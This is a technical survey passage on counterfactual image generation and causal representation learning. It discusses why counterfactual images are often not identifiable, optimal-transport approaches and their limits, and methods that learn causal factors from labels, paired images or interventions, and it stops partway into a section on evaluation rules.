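Chen and colleagues study interventional images, and even these can be undetermined when there is a hidden confounder. In their CelebA test, the share of faces that would have heavy makeup if everyone were young could be anywhere from 14 to 67 per cent. About 14 per cent of all the faces are young and wear heavy makeup, and about 53 per cent are not young. The data do not show how many of that 53 per cent would wear heavy makeup if they were young, so the lower bound assumes that none would and the upper bound assumes that all would. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1990.

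These bounds apply to a single number, such as the share of faces with heavy makeup. A distribution of images has no lowest or highest value, so Chen and colleagues generate several candidate distributions instead, using a method they call a *causal bootstrap*. It works as follows:

1. Represent the hidden confounder as a limited number of clusters, and train a model to estimate which cluster each photograph belongs to.
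2. During training, reward the model for being unsure about the clusters. A weight $\gamma$ sets the size of the reward.
3. Repeat the training with different values of $\gamma$.
4. Keep the models that still reproduce the observed data well, and draw interventional images from each.

Changing how the model sorts photographs into clusters can change how much of a correlation it attributes to the hidden cause. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small weight $\gamma$ shifts the interventional images in proportion to $\gamma$ but worsens the training score only in proportion to $\gamma^2$. This result holds only near $\gamma = 0$, whereas the experiments used weights up to 100. The value of $\gamma$ also does not measure how strong the confounding is.

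The table compares the predictions, in per cent, with the correct values.

| Share after the intervention | Bounds | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 10$ | $\gamma = 100$ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue background, every digit a 0 | 28 to 82 | 57 | 54 | 49 | 72 | 40 |
| Blue background, every digit a 1 | 42 to 88 | 61 | 56 | 54 | 83 | 60 |
| Heavy makeup, nobody young | 26 to 73 | 42 | 57 | 48 | 40 | 33 |
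| Heavy makeup, everyone young | 14 to 67 | 44 | 51 | 48 | 39 | 46 |

All sixteen predictions lie within the bounds, and they vary much more than the repeated runs of Pan and Bareinboim's generator did. But in two of the four rows, the correct value is lower than every prediction, so the spread is not a reliable margin of error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee full coverage of the possibilities or find the exact ends of the range. Some of the spread may also come from a looser fit to the data. In the models for coloured digits, the label frequencies were typically off by 0.7 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the weight.

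They also tried the method on chest X-rays, where pneumonia was the factor to change and the confounder combined the patient's age with the view. Here they compared whole collections of images using FID, which measures the distance between them. Averaged over three weights, the causal bootstrap's images were 284 from unconfounded X-rays, compared with 355 for an ordinary autoencoder and 408 for Pan and Bareinboim's generator. All three distances are large, so even the causal bootstrap's images probably look quite unlike real X-rays.

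## Which assumptions make the counterfactual image unique?

Many different mechanisms fit the same labelled photographs and causal graph, and they can produce different counterfactual images. To get a single counterfactual image, researchers have to restrict the mechanism. A simple restriction is enough when the variable is one number, such as brightness, but images need a stronger restriction that is harder to justify.

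### Keeping the same percentile

For one number, it is enough that the mechanism always increases with its noise. In Pawlowski and colleagues' digits, brightness rises with $U_b$ at every thickness. The digit with thickness 2.5 and brightness 183 had $U_b = 1$, which makes it brighter than about 84 per cent of digits of that thickness. At thickness 3.5 its brightness would be 241, and that is again brighter than 84 per cent of digits of that thickness. In general,

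$$x^* = F_{a^*}^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big),$$

where $F_a(x)$ is the share of cases with parents $a$ whose value is at most $x$. Both functions on the right can be estimated from data, so every increasing mechanism that fits the data gives the same counterfactual.

The noise must also be independent of the parents, and the mechanism's output must either increase with the noise for every parent value or decrease with it for every parent value. One of the two generators that disagreed about the rainy sky broke this second condition, because increasing the noise brightened its sky on a sunny day but darkened it on a rainy one.

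Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, prove the result for one number and credit it to earlier work by Lu and colleagues. To test it on these digits, they trained one normalising flow to fit the brightness data, then trained a second to fit the same data while producing different counterfactuals from the first. The second flow's fit got worse as soon as its counterfactuals began to differ. When they repeated the test with two noise terms and two outputs, the second network's counterfactuals could differ a great deal before its fit got worse. The mean squared difference reached roughly the size of the change the intervention itself produced.

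An assumption can make the counterfactual unique and still give the wrong answer. Assuming that ageing never removes grey hair is the same as assuming that a person keeps the same percentile, but for a variable with only two values. This assumption gave the young man in Pan and Bareinboim's face model a 0.25 probability of turning grey, but the true value in that model is 0.4. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) compare the assumption to one from epidemiology, that exposure to a risk factor never lowers anyone's risk of disease, and add that whether it is appropriate depends on the context.

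### Turning the noise

Images have no obvious percentile, since one image can be brighter than another in some places and darker in others. Two models can therefore produce different counterfactual images in a way that is not possible when the outcome is a single number.

Two generators each produce pictures with two pixels. On a sunny day, both generators set each pixel to 0.7 plus 0.1 times its own noise term, and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. On a rainy day, the first generator sets each pixel to 0.4 plus 0.1 times the same noise term. The second does the same after rotating the pair of noise terms by 90 degrees, which sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of independent standard normal noise, so both generators produce the same distribution of photographs in each kind of weather.

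A sunny photograph with the values $(0.8, 0.7)$ has the noise $(1, 0)$. Its rainy version is $(0.5, 0.4)$ in the first generator and $(0.4, 0.5)$ in the second, so only the second generator changes which pixel is brighter.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman apply this argument to any mechanism with several noise terms. They split the parent values into two groups and rotate the noise in only one group. This leaves the data unchanged, but it generally changes counterfactuals that move the parents from a value in one group to a value in the other. A rotation has one free angle in two dimensions and about 680 million for an image of 192 by 192 pixels.

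Requiring the mechanism to be *bijective*, meaning that each image comes from exactly one noise value, does not make the counterfactual image unique. Both rainy-day generators already meet this requirement. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) makes the same point with a single noise term.

The same 2023 paper established an exception, which De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe. Suppose a recorded variable $Z$, such as the hospital, accounts for all the confounding between the parents and the noise. The noise might be centred on $(1, 0)$ at one hospital and on $(0, 2)$ at another. Rotating the noise for some parent values would move these centres, and the change would be detectable in the photographs. Bijective mechanisms are then enough to make the counterfactual image unique, provided that $Z$ influences the noise strongly and in enough different ways.

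For $d$ pixels, the proof requires at least $d + 1$ values of $Z$, which is 36,865 for a 192-by-192 image. If $Z$ were the hospital, it would have too few values. Oddly, the result also implies that data with recorded confounding can determine a counterfactual that randomised data leave undetermined.

### The cheapest map from noise to images

Without such a variable, something else has to rule out the rotations. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use *optimal transport*, the theory of turning one probability distribution into another at the lowest cost. For each set of parents $a$, they choose the function that moves the noise $U$ as little as possible on average:

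$$T_a = \arg\min_{T} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert U - T(U) \rVert^2,$$

where $T$ must turn the noise into the distribution of images with those parents. Abduction runs this function backwards, and prediction runs the one for the new parents forwards:

$$x^* = T_{a^*}\big(T_a^{-1}(x)\big).$$

A 1991 theorem by Yann Brenier guarantees that exactly one map from noise to images minimizes the average squared distance between input and output, provided that the noise has a probability density and both distributions have finite variance. When the noise and the output are each a single number, this map sends each percentile of the noise to the same percentile of the output. In the two-pixel example, this map is the generator that does not rotate the noise.

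The cheapest map is also *monotone* in the sense that

$$\langle T(u) - T(v),\, u - v \rangle \ge 0$$

for any two noise values $u$ and $v$. The brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when two arrows point more than 90 degrees apart. So if the noise moves in some direction, the image never moves against it.

This inequality would not be enough by itself, because a 30-degree rotation also satisfies it. Minimizing the cost excludes the rotation. For example, if twelve points are evenly spaced around a circle, a 30-degree rotation moves each point to its neighbour's place, but leaving every point where it is fills the same twelve places at zero cost.

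The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- The causal graph is correct, and there is no confounding between the parents and the image.
- The noise has as many dimensions as the image, and its distribution is fixed in advance. The main theorem uses noise spread evenly over a cube.
- The noise and the images each have a density that stays between two positive limits on a bounded convex region. This makes the map reversible.

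The last condition fits real images badly. In a convex region, the average of any two possible X-rays is another possible X-ray, but averaging two people's chest X-rays usually gives a picture with two overlapping sets of ribs. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues accept that the conditions may not hold and say that they are often stricter than necessary. They suggest adding a little random noise to the images so that a density exists. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* describes the conditions as demanding in practice.

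Nobody can compute the optimal transport map exactly for large images, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it with a flow. To train the flow, they draw a batch of images and a batch of noise arrays, and pair them so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. Ordinary flow training pairs them at random. As the batches grow, the flow approaches the optimal transport map.

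The pairing makes the noise depend on the parents if a batch mixes images with different parent values. Suppose the noise values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the batch holds two young faces with brightness 0.1 and 0.3 and two old faces with brightness 0.7 and 0.9. The pairing with the smallest total distance matches the low noise values to the young faces and the high ones to the old faces, so the noise depends on age when it should be independent of it. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by filling each batch with images that have the same parent values. Because age is continuous, they group it into narrow bins.

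### Ellipses and X-rays

They first tested the method on a problem with known answers, adapted from the 2023 work on bijective models. Each case is an ellipse with two hidden widths, $U_0$ and $U_1$. The model receives one point on the ellipse and its angle $a$, and has to work out where the point would be at every other angle. The correct coordinates are

$$X_0 = U_0(2 + \sin a), \qquad X_1 = U_1(2 + \cos a).$$

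The researchers chose the angle at random so that it was independent of the widths.

| Model | Average error in the counterfactual points |
|---|---|
| Earlier flow | 607% |
| New flow, pairing across mixed parents | 47.0% |
| New flow, random pairing | 2.30% |
| New flow, pairing within matched parents | 0.76% |

Matching the parents gave the lowest error, but optimal transport explains only a small part of the improvement on the earlier flow. The new flow with random pairing, which does not guarantee uniqueness, already had an error of 2.30 per cent. The earlier flow had an error of 1 per cent when it could use a recorded confounder.

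Two features of the test favour the new method. First, the correct mechanism stretches each coordinate by a positive factor, and such a stretch is itself the optimal transport map from the true widths. Second, the researchers chose which version of each trained model to keep by its counterfactual error on validation data. That error cannot be measured for real photographs, because nobody has the correct counterfactuals.

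Next they trained the flow on 192-by-192 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. In their causal graph, sex, recorded race, age and disease all cause the image, and age also causes disease. They compared how well a classifier could predict each attribute from real and counterfactual images. After an intervention on race, the AUC for race differed from its value on real images by 8.64 points with the earlier hierarchical autoencoder, 3.36 points with a later version of that autoencoder, and 0.05 points with the new flow.

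Most of this gain also came from the flow itself, since the difference was still 2.25 points with random pairing. After an intervention on disease, random pairing was slightly better than matched pairing. The new flow was worse than the autoencoder at changing age. Its images raised the error of an age predictor by 0.84 years, compared with 0.45 years for the autoencoder's images.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that hidden confounding or poorly approximated optimal transport may explain the mixed results. They could fit only 64 images in a batch, very few for a space with 36,864 dimensions, so the trained network is at best a rough approximation of the map their theorem describes.

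They also warn that good scores neither show that a counterfactual is identified nor provide evidence of causal validity. This follows from the rotation argument. A model that rotated the noise whenever race changed would still produce X-rays with the correct distribution for the new label, so the classifier would do equally well on them. Reversing the change would also restore the original image, as it did with the two models of smiling. In the ellipse example, the flow trained on mixed parents returned close to the starting point when the researchers reversed its edits, even though its counterfactuals were wrong by 47 per cent.

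### Do monotone maps combine into a monotone map?

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues state that the whole counterfactual map, from the old image to the new one, is also monotone, which would mean that it preserves the order of images much as the percentile rule preserves the order of numbers. But the combination of two monotone maps is not always monotone.

Consider two-pixel images, with each pixel measured as a difference from its average. Let the following matrices undo the old mechanism and apply the new one:

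$$T_a^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{a^*} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each is monotone. Now take two images that differ by $(1, -0.5)$, so that the first pixel is brighter in one of them and the second pixel is darker. The first matrix turns this difference into $(0.55, 0.4)$, and the second turns that into $(0.55, 4)$. The inner product of the original and final differences is

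$$1 \times 0.55 + (-0.5) \times 4 = -1.45.$$

It is negative, so the combined map is not monotone. The image with the darker second pixel now has the brighter one.

This example meets all the conditions of the theorem. If the noise is uniform on a square, both mechanisms turn it into images spread evenly over a parallelogram, which is convex. The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its proof replaces the ordinary inner product with one weighted by the derivative of $T_a^{-1}$. In the example, the weighted product is $0.55 \times 0.55 + 4 \times 0.4 \approx 1.9$, which is positive, but this does not imply that the ordinary inner product is positive.

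A remark in the paper's appendix gives a condition that would exclude the example, but the theorem does not include it. The counterfactual map is monotone in the ordinary sense if the symmetric part of its derivative has no negative eigenvalues. This holds, for instance, when the derivatives of the two maps *commute*, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same matrix. The two matrices above do not commute. *Partitioning signal classes using transport transforms for data analysis and machine learning* (2020) proves that two optimal transport maps can combine into another optimal transport map only if their derivatives commute.

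The counterfactual is still unique once the noise distribution is fixed, because Brenier's theorem gives one $T_a$ and one $T_{a^*}$ and there is only one way to combine them. However, the combined map is not guaranteed to preserve order.

The choice of noise distribution, however, can change the answer. In the example, if the noise is two independent standard normal numbers, a difference of $(1, -0.5)$ becomes $(0.55, 4)$. Suppose instead that the noise has the same distribution as the images with the old parents. The first map is then the identity, and the optimal transport map to the new images turns the same difference into about $(0.68, -0.04)$. Both choices fit the same data and follow the same rule, but the second pixel differs by 4 under one and by almost nothing under the other.

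Two models give the same counterfactuals only if a single function converts one model's noise into the other's and makes their mechanisms agree for every parent value. Optimal transport maps from different noise distributions need not meet this condition. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of noise makes the counterfactual indeterminate, but they treat the choice as essentially arbitrary after proving only that some function always converts one noise distribution into another.

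### Fact or convention?

*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) compares three other ways to extend the percentile rule to many dimensions.

| Rule | What someone must choose | Does changing in two stages give the same result as changing at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest map straight from the old images to the new ones | A measure of cost | Not always |
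| Cheapest maps through a shared noise distribution | A measure of cost and a noise distribution | Yes |
| Percentiles, one coordinate at a time | An order for the coordinates | Yes |

The three rules agree when there is only one coordinate but generally differ when there are more. Under the first rule, the direct map, ageing someone from 35 to 50 and then to 65 can give a different face from ageing them to 65 in one step. This cannot happen in a structural causal model, so De Lara and Ganassali conclude that the direct map often cannot represent counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. The coordinate-by-coordinate rule always matches some causal model without loops, but it needs a causal order, which pixels do not have. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use the shared-noise rule, which avoids both problems but depends heavily on the noise distribution.

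Every rule in the table reproduces the same photographs and the same results of randomised experiments. De Lara and Ganassali therefore describe the choice between rules as untestable, and they advise against choosing one on the grounds that its map looks natural. Matching people by percentile may be a sensible way to compare two groups even if it does not show what would happen to someone who moved between them.

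The least-cost map also depends on how the image is stored. Changing the units or applying a different brightness curve changes squared distances but not percentiles. Doubling the scale of the red values can change which map has the least cost, and with it the counterfactual image. How a patient's chest would have looked does not depend on a file format, which is a strong reason to regard least cost as a convention.

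Sometimes the convention gives an answer that anyone can check. Imagine a rough plaster wall with a lamp on one side. Slopes that face the lamp look bright, and slopes that face away look dark. In a simple model, the brightness of a pixel is

$$X = 0.5 + 0.2\,L\,S,$$

where $L$ is 1 if the lamp is on the right and $-1$ if it is on the left, and $S$ is the slope at that point. If slopes in both directions are equally common, photographs taken under the two lamps have the same distribution. The cheapest maps from noise are then identical for both lamps, and the predicted counterfactual is the original photograph. A pixel of 0.7 would stay at 0.7. In fact, moving the lamp to the other side turns it into 0.3, as a second photograph would show.

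The least-cost rule can be tested for lighting, because a lamp can be moved back and forth in front of the same wall, and in this case the rule is false. It can't be tested this way for ageing, because nobody can photograph the same person on the same day at both 35 and 65. For ageing, the rule makes the counterfactual image unique but gives little reason to believe that the image is correct.

### Mechanisms that change direction

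In the wall example, the same slope makes a pixel brighter under one lamp and darker under the other. Most results on unique counterfactuals assume that such reversals don't happen. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) brings many of those results together under *triangular monotone* models, in which the variables have a fixed causal order and each variable either always increases or always decreases with its own noise.

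Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, keep the order but allow the effect of noise to reverse direction. Their motivating example is physical contact, where the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on how something touches it. They replace monotonicity with two conditions. First, for fixed parents, each value of a variable must come from exactly one noise value. Second, if another model fits the same data, the function that converts one model's noise into the other's must be the same for every parent value.

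Together these conditions make every counterfactual unique. Tan and colleagues show with a pair of models that the first condition is not enough:

$$Y := \operatorname{sgn}(X)\,U_Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y := U_Y,$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}(X)$ is the sign of $X$ and $U_Y$ is standard normal. Both produce the same data. If $X = 1$ and $Y = 2$, changing $X$ to $-1$ gives $Y = -2$ in the first model and $Y = 2$ in the second. The wall has the same form, with the lamp as $X$ and the slope as the noise.

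The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion. If a model has continuous noise, reversing the noise for half of the parent values always gives another model that fits the data. The function relating the two models then depends on the parents, so the original model fails the condition too. Taken literally, the condition excludes even the ordinary monotone models that Tan and colleagues want to include. It can help only after the alternative models have been limited, for example by specifying when the direction reverses.

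The theorem establishes that two given models produce the same counterfactuals if the conversion between their noise terms does not depend on the parents. The pair above shows that the models can disagree when it does.

Tan and colleagues also built a network that learns when each mechanism reverses. On simulated data with abrupt reversals, its mean squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone model. With gradual reversals, the errors were 0.10 and 0.59. In a simulated door-opening task, the network correctly predicted every counterfactual success or failure. In a pushing task with few reversals, it predicted only 56 per cent of outcomes correctly, while a simple linear model predicted 75 per cent. All these tests used short lists of numbers, such as positions and angles, instead of images.

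If the noise is symmetric, as it is for the wall, a network cannot learn from observations alone when the direction reverses. For the wall, the physics of light provides the missing information, and anyone who knew the slope at each point could compute the correct picture under the other lamp. But the photographs have no slope labels.

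## Can a model find the causal factors from pixels alone?

No method can reliably find the causal factors from unlabelled photographs alone, because different sets of factors can produce the same photographs. With labels, or with images of the same system under different interventions, a method can find the factors, but only under strong conditions.

Schölkopf and colleagues call this problem *causal representation learning*. The task is to recover the factors $S$ behind an image $X = g(S)$, and the mechanisms that connect them, when neither $S$ nor $g$ is given. In one of their examples, a finger moves and displaces a cube. This changes many pixels, but very little in a description based on the positions of the finger and the cube. They suggest searching for descriptions in which a change in the world affects only a few mechanisms.

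### Two descriptions of one ball

Suppose every image shows a ball, and its horizontal position $Z_1$ and brightness $Z_2$ are independent standard normal numbers. Now define two other numbers:

$$W_1 = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad W_2 = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are also independent and standard normal. A generator can start from them, convert them back to position and brightness, and draw the ball. It then produces the same distribution of images as a generator that starts from $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Rotating the exogenous noise had a similar effect when the factors were labelled, but here the rotation applies to the factors themselves.

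We start with an image of a centred ball of average brightness, for which all four numbers are 0, and set the first latent variable to 1.

| Generator | Position after $do(\text{latent 1} = 1)$ | Brightness after it |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from $Z_1, Z_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Starts from $W_1, W_2$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Changing the same latent moves the ball in one generator, but both moves and brightens it in the other. An instruction such as $do(\text{latent 3} = 1)$ therefore has a meaning only for a particular trained network, because another network that fits the images equally well may use that coordinate for something else.

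In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ preserve the distribution of the factors but make every new factor depend on every old one. Even if the factors are not normally distributed, one can replace each with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotate the resulting vector, and convert back.

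A method could still succeed if its built-in assumptions suit the images. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple objects. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder designed to separate the factors, mostly by encouraging the latent variables to be independent. Encouraging independence cannot help with the ball, because the variables in each description of it are already independent.

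The theorem covers only independent factors. Causally related factors bring a further ambiguity, which von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) describe in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. A generator can use the exogenous noise terms as its factors and build the mechanisms into the function that draws the image. In Pawlowski and colleagues' digits, for example, it could use thickness and the brightness noise $U_b$, with no arrow between them, and produce the same images. But fixing $U_b$ would still let brightness vary with thickness, whereas fixing brightness itself would make all the digits equally bright.

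### Labels

Labels of the ball's position in each image resolve this ambiguity, because they show that $W_1$ also varies with brightness and so is not the position.

*CausalVAE*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), is an autoencoder that uses labels in this way. One of its datasets shows a pendulum, a light and a shadow, where the angles of the pendulum and the light determine the shadow's position and length. People supply these four concepts, each of which has a label $u_i$ and a latent variable $z_i$. Training pulls $z_i$ towards a normal distribution centred on $u_i$. A layer in the middle of the network holds a mechanism for each latent variable and learns the causal graph from the data, including which variables are the parents of each one.

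In the example images, changing the pendulum's angle also changed the shadow in a physically sensible way. In CelebA portraits, adding a smile affected the mouth, but opening the mouth did not add a smile. The next table shows how closely the latent variables matched the labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. The version without labels also lacked part of the causal layer.

| Images | CausalVAE | Labels, no causal layer | CausalVAE without labels |
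|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 | 93.8 | 21.2 |
| Flowing water | 72.1 | 75.5 | 22.8 |
| Faces, smile and related labels | 83.7 | 78.8 | 27.2 |
| Faces, beard and related labels | 92.3 | 89.8 | 11.4 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the labels. The causal layer helps pass on the effects of an intervention, but it contributed little to finding the factors. *DiffusionCounterfactuals*, by Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2024), guides a diffusion model with a similar causal layer and still trains on the true values of the factors.

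### Pairs of images from before and after a change

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels with pairs of images. Each pair shows a system before and after an intervention on one randomly chosen factor, with no record of which one. Noise that the intervention does not affect stays the same, so the second image is a counterfactual version of the first.

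Moving the ball from 0 to 1 without changing its brightness changes only $Z_1$ in the first description, but in the second, $W_1$ and $W_2$ both go from 0 to 0.71. If each intervention targets a single factor, the images before and after the move rule out the second description.

Counting changes is harder when the factors affect one another, because an intervention on a cause also changes its effects. Brehmer and colleagues' *implicit latent causal model* avoids this problem by encoding each image as the noise values that would have produced it under the original mechanisms. If someone makes a digit thicker, its brightness also changes, but the noise value for brightness, $U_b$, does not. An intervention on one factor always changes exactly one of these noise values.

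They proved that two models of this kind produce the same distribution of pairs only if they have the same factors and the same graph, apart from relabelling and rescaling. The theorem requires the following:

- The factors are real numbers, and both models have the same number of them.
- Each image corresponds to only one setting of the factors, and each factor's value, given its parents, to only one noise value.
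- Every factor is the target in some of the pairs.
- The interventions are *perfect*, which means that they cut a factor off from its parents. Here they give it a random new value instead of a constant.

In one test, a simulated robot arm pressed buttons that switched on lights, and the lights could switch on other lights. The model's latent variables scored 0.97 out of 1 for separating the true factors, compared with 0.34 for a similar model that assumed independent factors. The first model also recovered the correct causal graph. When the researchers varied its latent variable for the arm and held the others fixed, only the arm moved, but when they intervened on that variable and computed the effects on the others, lights came on too.

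The method worked reliably only if the lights had a continuous range of brightness. It had trouble separating the factors when the lights could only be on or off, and in other simulated systems its performance declined beyond about ten factors.

The pairs are also hard to obtain outside a simulator. A video of someone switching lamps on and off comes close, but other things can change between frames. Nobody can supply such a pair for ageing.

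### Collections of images under different interventions

Several theorems since 2023 use separate collections of images, each made under a different intervention, and do not require images in one collection to be paired with images in another.

Suppose two collections come from perfect interventions on the ball's position. In the first its position is normal with mean 0, in the second it is normal with mean 1, and both have variance 1. Nothing else differs. An image with the ball at position $v$ is then more common in the second collection than in the first by a factor of

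$$\frac{p_2(v)}{p_1(v)} = e^{\,v - 1/2}.$$

Everything in the picture except position, including brightness, cancels out of the ratio. The ratio always rises with $v$, so sorting the images by it sorts them by position, even if nobody has identified position as the difference. A classifier trained to tell the two collections apart can estimate the ratio from pixels.

This is the main idea behind a theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which covers any number of factors and any smooth mechanisms. The data must include two different perfect interventions on each factor. The researcher must know which pairs of collections share a target, but need not know what the target is. The ratio for each pair must either always rise or always fall as the factor increases. As in the theorem about paired images, the number of factors must be known, and each image must determine the factors' values.

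With only two factors, one collection of ordinary images and one perfect intervention on each factor are enough to identify the factors, provided that the original and altered mechanisms do not match by an unlikely coincidence. Imperfect interventions, which leave a factor partly dependent on its causal parents, are generally not enough. If they changed only the noise, a model that used the noise terms in place of the factors would fit the data just as well.

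Other theorems need less data but restrict the model more. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) requires only one intervention per factor, even if the targets are unknown, provided the factors are normally distributed and affect one another linearly. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows interventions on several factors at once, but the observations must be weighted sums of the factors. Pixel values are not weighted sums of factors such as a ball's position, because moving the ball twice as far does not change each pixel by twice as much.

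In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) study how much data this takes in practice, again for a model that mixes the factors with a matrix. The number of interventions they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Their guarantees hold for a limited number of samples, whereas most earlier theorems assume unlimited data.

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* that the conditions of existing theorems seldom all hold at once outside the laboratory, so they prove a weaker result. If the available interventions always change position and brightness together, their theorem recovers the two as a block, separate from the rest of the scene, but does not separate them from each other. The block must include all the causes of its members, and the interventions must be varied enough to affect it in every direction.

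### Relabelling and rescaling

Even when all the conditions hold, the best possible result is

$$\hat{Z}_j = \psi_j\big(Z_{\pi(j)}\big),$$

where $\hat{Z}_j$ is a learned factor, $\pi$ reorders the true factors and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of one number. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) calls this the simplest and most interpretable case. Brehmer and colleagues illustrate it with a row of standing stones that knock one another over. One model records whether the $i$th stone from the front is standing, and an equivalent model records whether the $i$th stone from the back has fallen.

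Rescaling here includes stretching a scale unevenly or reversing it. If latent 3 is the angle of a lamp, setting it to 1 might mean 10 degrees or 40. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventional data can remove this ambiguity, and conclude that the learned factors alone are not enough to predict the exact outcomes of interventions. Rescaling does not change the strength of one factor's influence on another, when that strength is measured in units of information. A person can also look at the images for several values of latent 3, recognise the lamp and measure its angle, but that amounts to adding a few labels.

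Unpaired collections also leave the counterfactual image open, as randomised experiments do, so the assumptions about noise from the previous section are still necessary.

### A test with real light

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes an experiment that meets the basic requirements for causal representation learning. A camera points down a tunnel at a lamp through two polarising filters. Five settings determine the image: the red, green and blue levels of the lamp and the angles of the two filters. The researchers controlled all five, so they knew which factors a model should find.

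Buchholz and colleagues' method was tested on 60,000 real images of the tunnel, 10,000 from each of six collections. The factors it found had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true settings, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.891 on simulated images of the same tunnel. The graph it learned from the real images also changed greatly from one training run to the next.

A simple network trained with labels could recover all five settings, so the information was in the images. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to lamp flicker and camera noise. The method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, which is true of the simulator but not of any real camera.

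They also tested two other kinds of method, and neither consistently recovered the factors. One received a sensor reading almost perfectly correlated with the angle of the second filter, and still failed to recover that angle.

### Intervene, Calibrate, Discover

A recent system from October 2026 starts from an easier position. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that the factors already have names and labels, and that only the graph and the mechanisms are unknown. They concentrate on a practical problem: a network may read a domino's tilt as 17 degrees when it is really 20, so an instruction to set the tilt to 20 goes wrong even if the graph is right. The system works in four stages:

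1. Train an autoencoder on labelled images, then freeze it.
2. Set each factor in turn to known values, and fit a curve that corrects the network's readings.
3. Estimate the graph from ordinary images, then use further interventions to find the directions of the arrows.
4. Learn the mechanisms, and compute counterfactual images by abduction, action and prediction.

The third stage needed interventions. In a test with seven factors, adding 1,800 interventional images was enough to recover the whole graph, while adding the same number of ordinary images left six arrows without a direction.

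Ding and colleagues compared their counterfactual images with the correct ones from a simulator. The table gives the mean squared pixel error, multiplied by 1,000, for four of the eight tasks.

| Task | Intervene, Calibrate, Discover | CausalVAE | Implicit latent causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 1.118 | 3.563 | 7.025 |
| Balance | 2.180 | 4.603 | 15.477 |
| Spring | 2.384 | 6.345 | 3.256 |
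| Seesaw | 8.264 | 11.745 | 5.234 |

The new system had the lowest error on every task but the seesaw, one of eight, where its error was 57.9 per cent above that of the implicit latent causal model. On pick-and-place, its error was 68.6 per cent below CausalVAE's. These figures exclude requests that a system could not carry out, so they do not measure how often each system succeeds.

A model can also have a low pixel error and still get the causal effect wrong. When Ding and colleagues retrained only the part of their system that draws the image, the pixel error on one test fell by 49 per cent, but the predicted positions of the objects did not change. They write that "sharper images alone are insufficient" and call for separate checks of whether the target, its descendants and everything else in the picture behaved as they should.

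Reading the factors accurately did not ensure accurate predictions either. An alternative that retrained the reading network read the factors slightly better than the calibrated system, but its error in predicting the effects of familiar interventions was about twice as large.

### Who supplies the interventions?

These methods learn causal factors from data in which someone has already changed those factors. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that the factors a method can extract, and how finely it divides them, depend on the interventions and other supervision available. Brehmer and colleagues mention a school of thought that defines causal variables as the aspects of a system that one can intervene on. Under that definition, this dependence would be unavoidable.

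The problem is not completely circular, because the experimenter need not know what each intervention does. Someone with a box of unmarked knobs can turn them one at a time, photograph the results and learn which factors they control. But what counts as a factor then depends on the knobs. Suppose one knob moves the ball to the right and brightens it, and another moves it to the right and dims it. A method that works perfectly will return $W_1$ and $W_2$, and $do(\text{latent 1} = 1)$ will mean turning the first knob.

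No one can directly set the age of a person being photographed. Portrait collections from different decades contain people of different ages, but they also differ in cameras, clothes and hairstyles. A method that treated the decades as interventions could at best recover all of these factors as one block.

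## How can a counterfactual image be judged when it cannot be photographed?

Most counterfactual images have no correct picture to compare against, so researchers test whether a generator satisfies rules that hold in every causal model. These tests detect many bad generators, but a generator can pass all of them and still produce the wrong picture.

### Three rules and three scores

In 1998, David Galles and Judea Pearl listed three properties that counterfactuals have in every structural causal model. Let $Y_{xw}(u)$ be the value $Y$ would take in case $u$ if someone set both $X = x$ and $W = w$.

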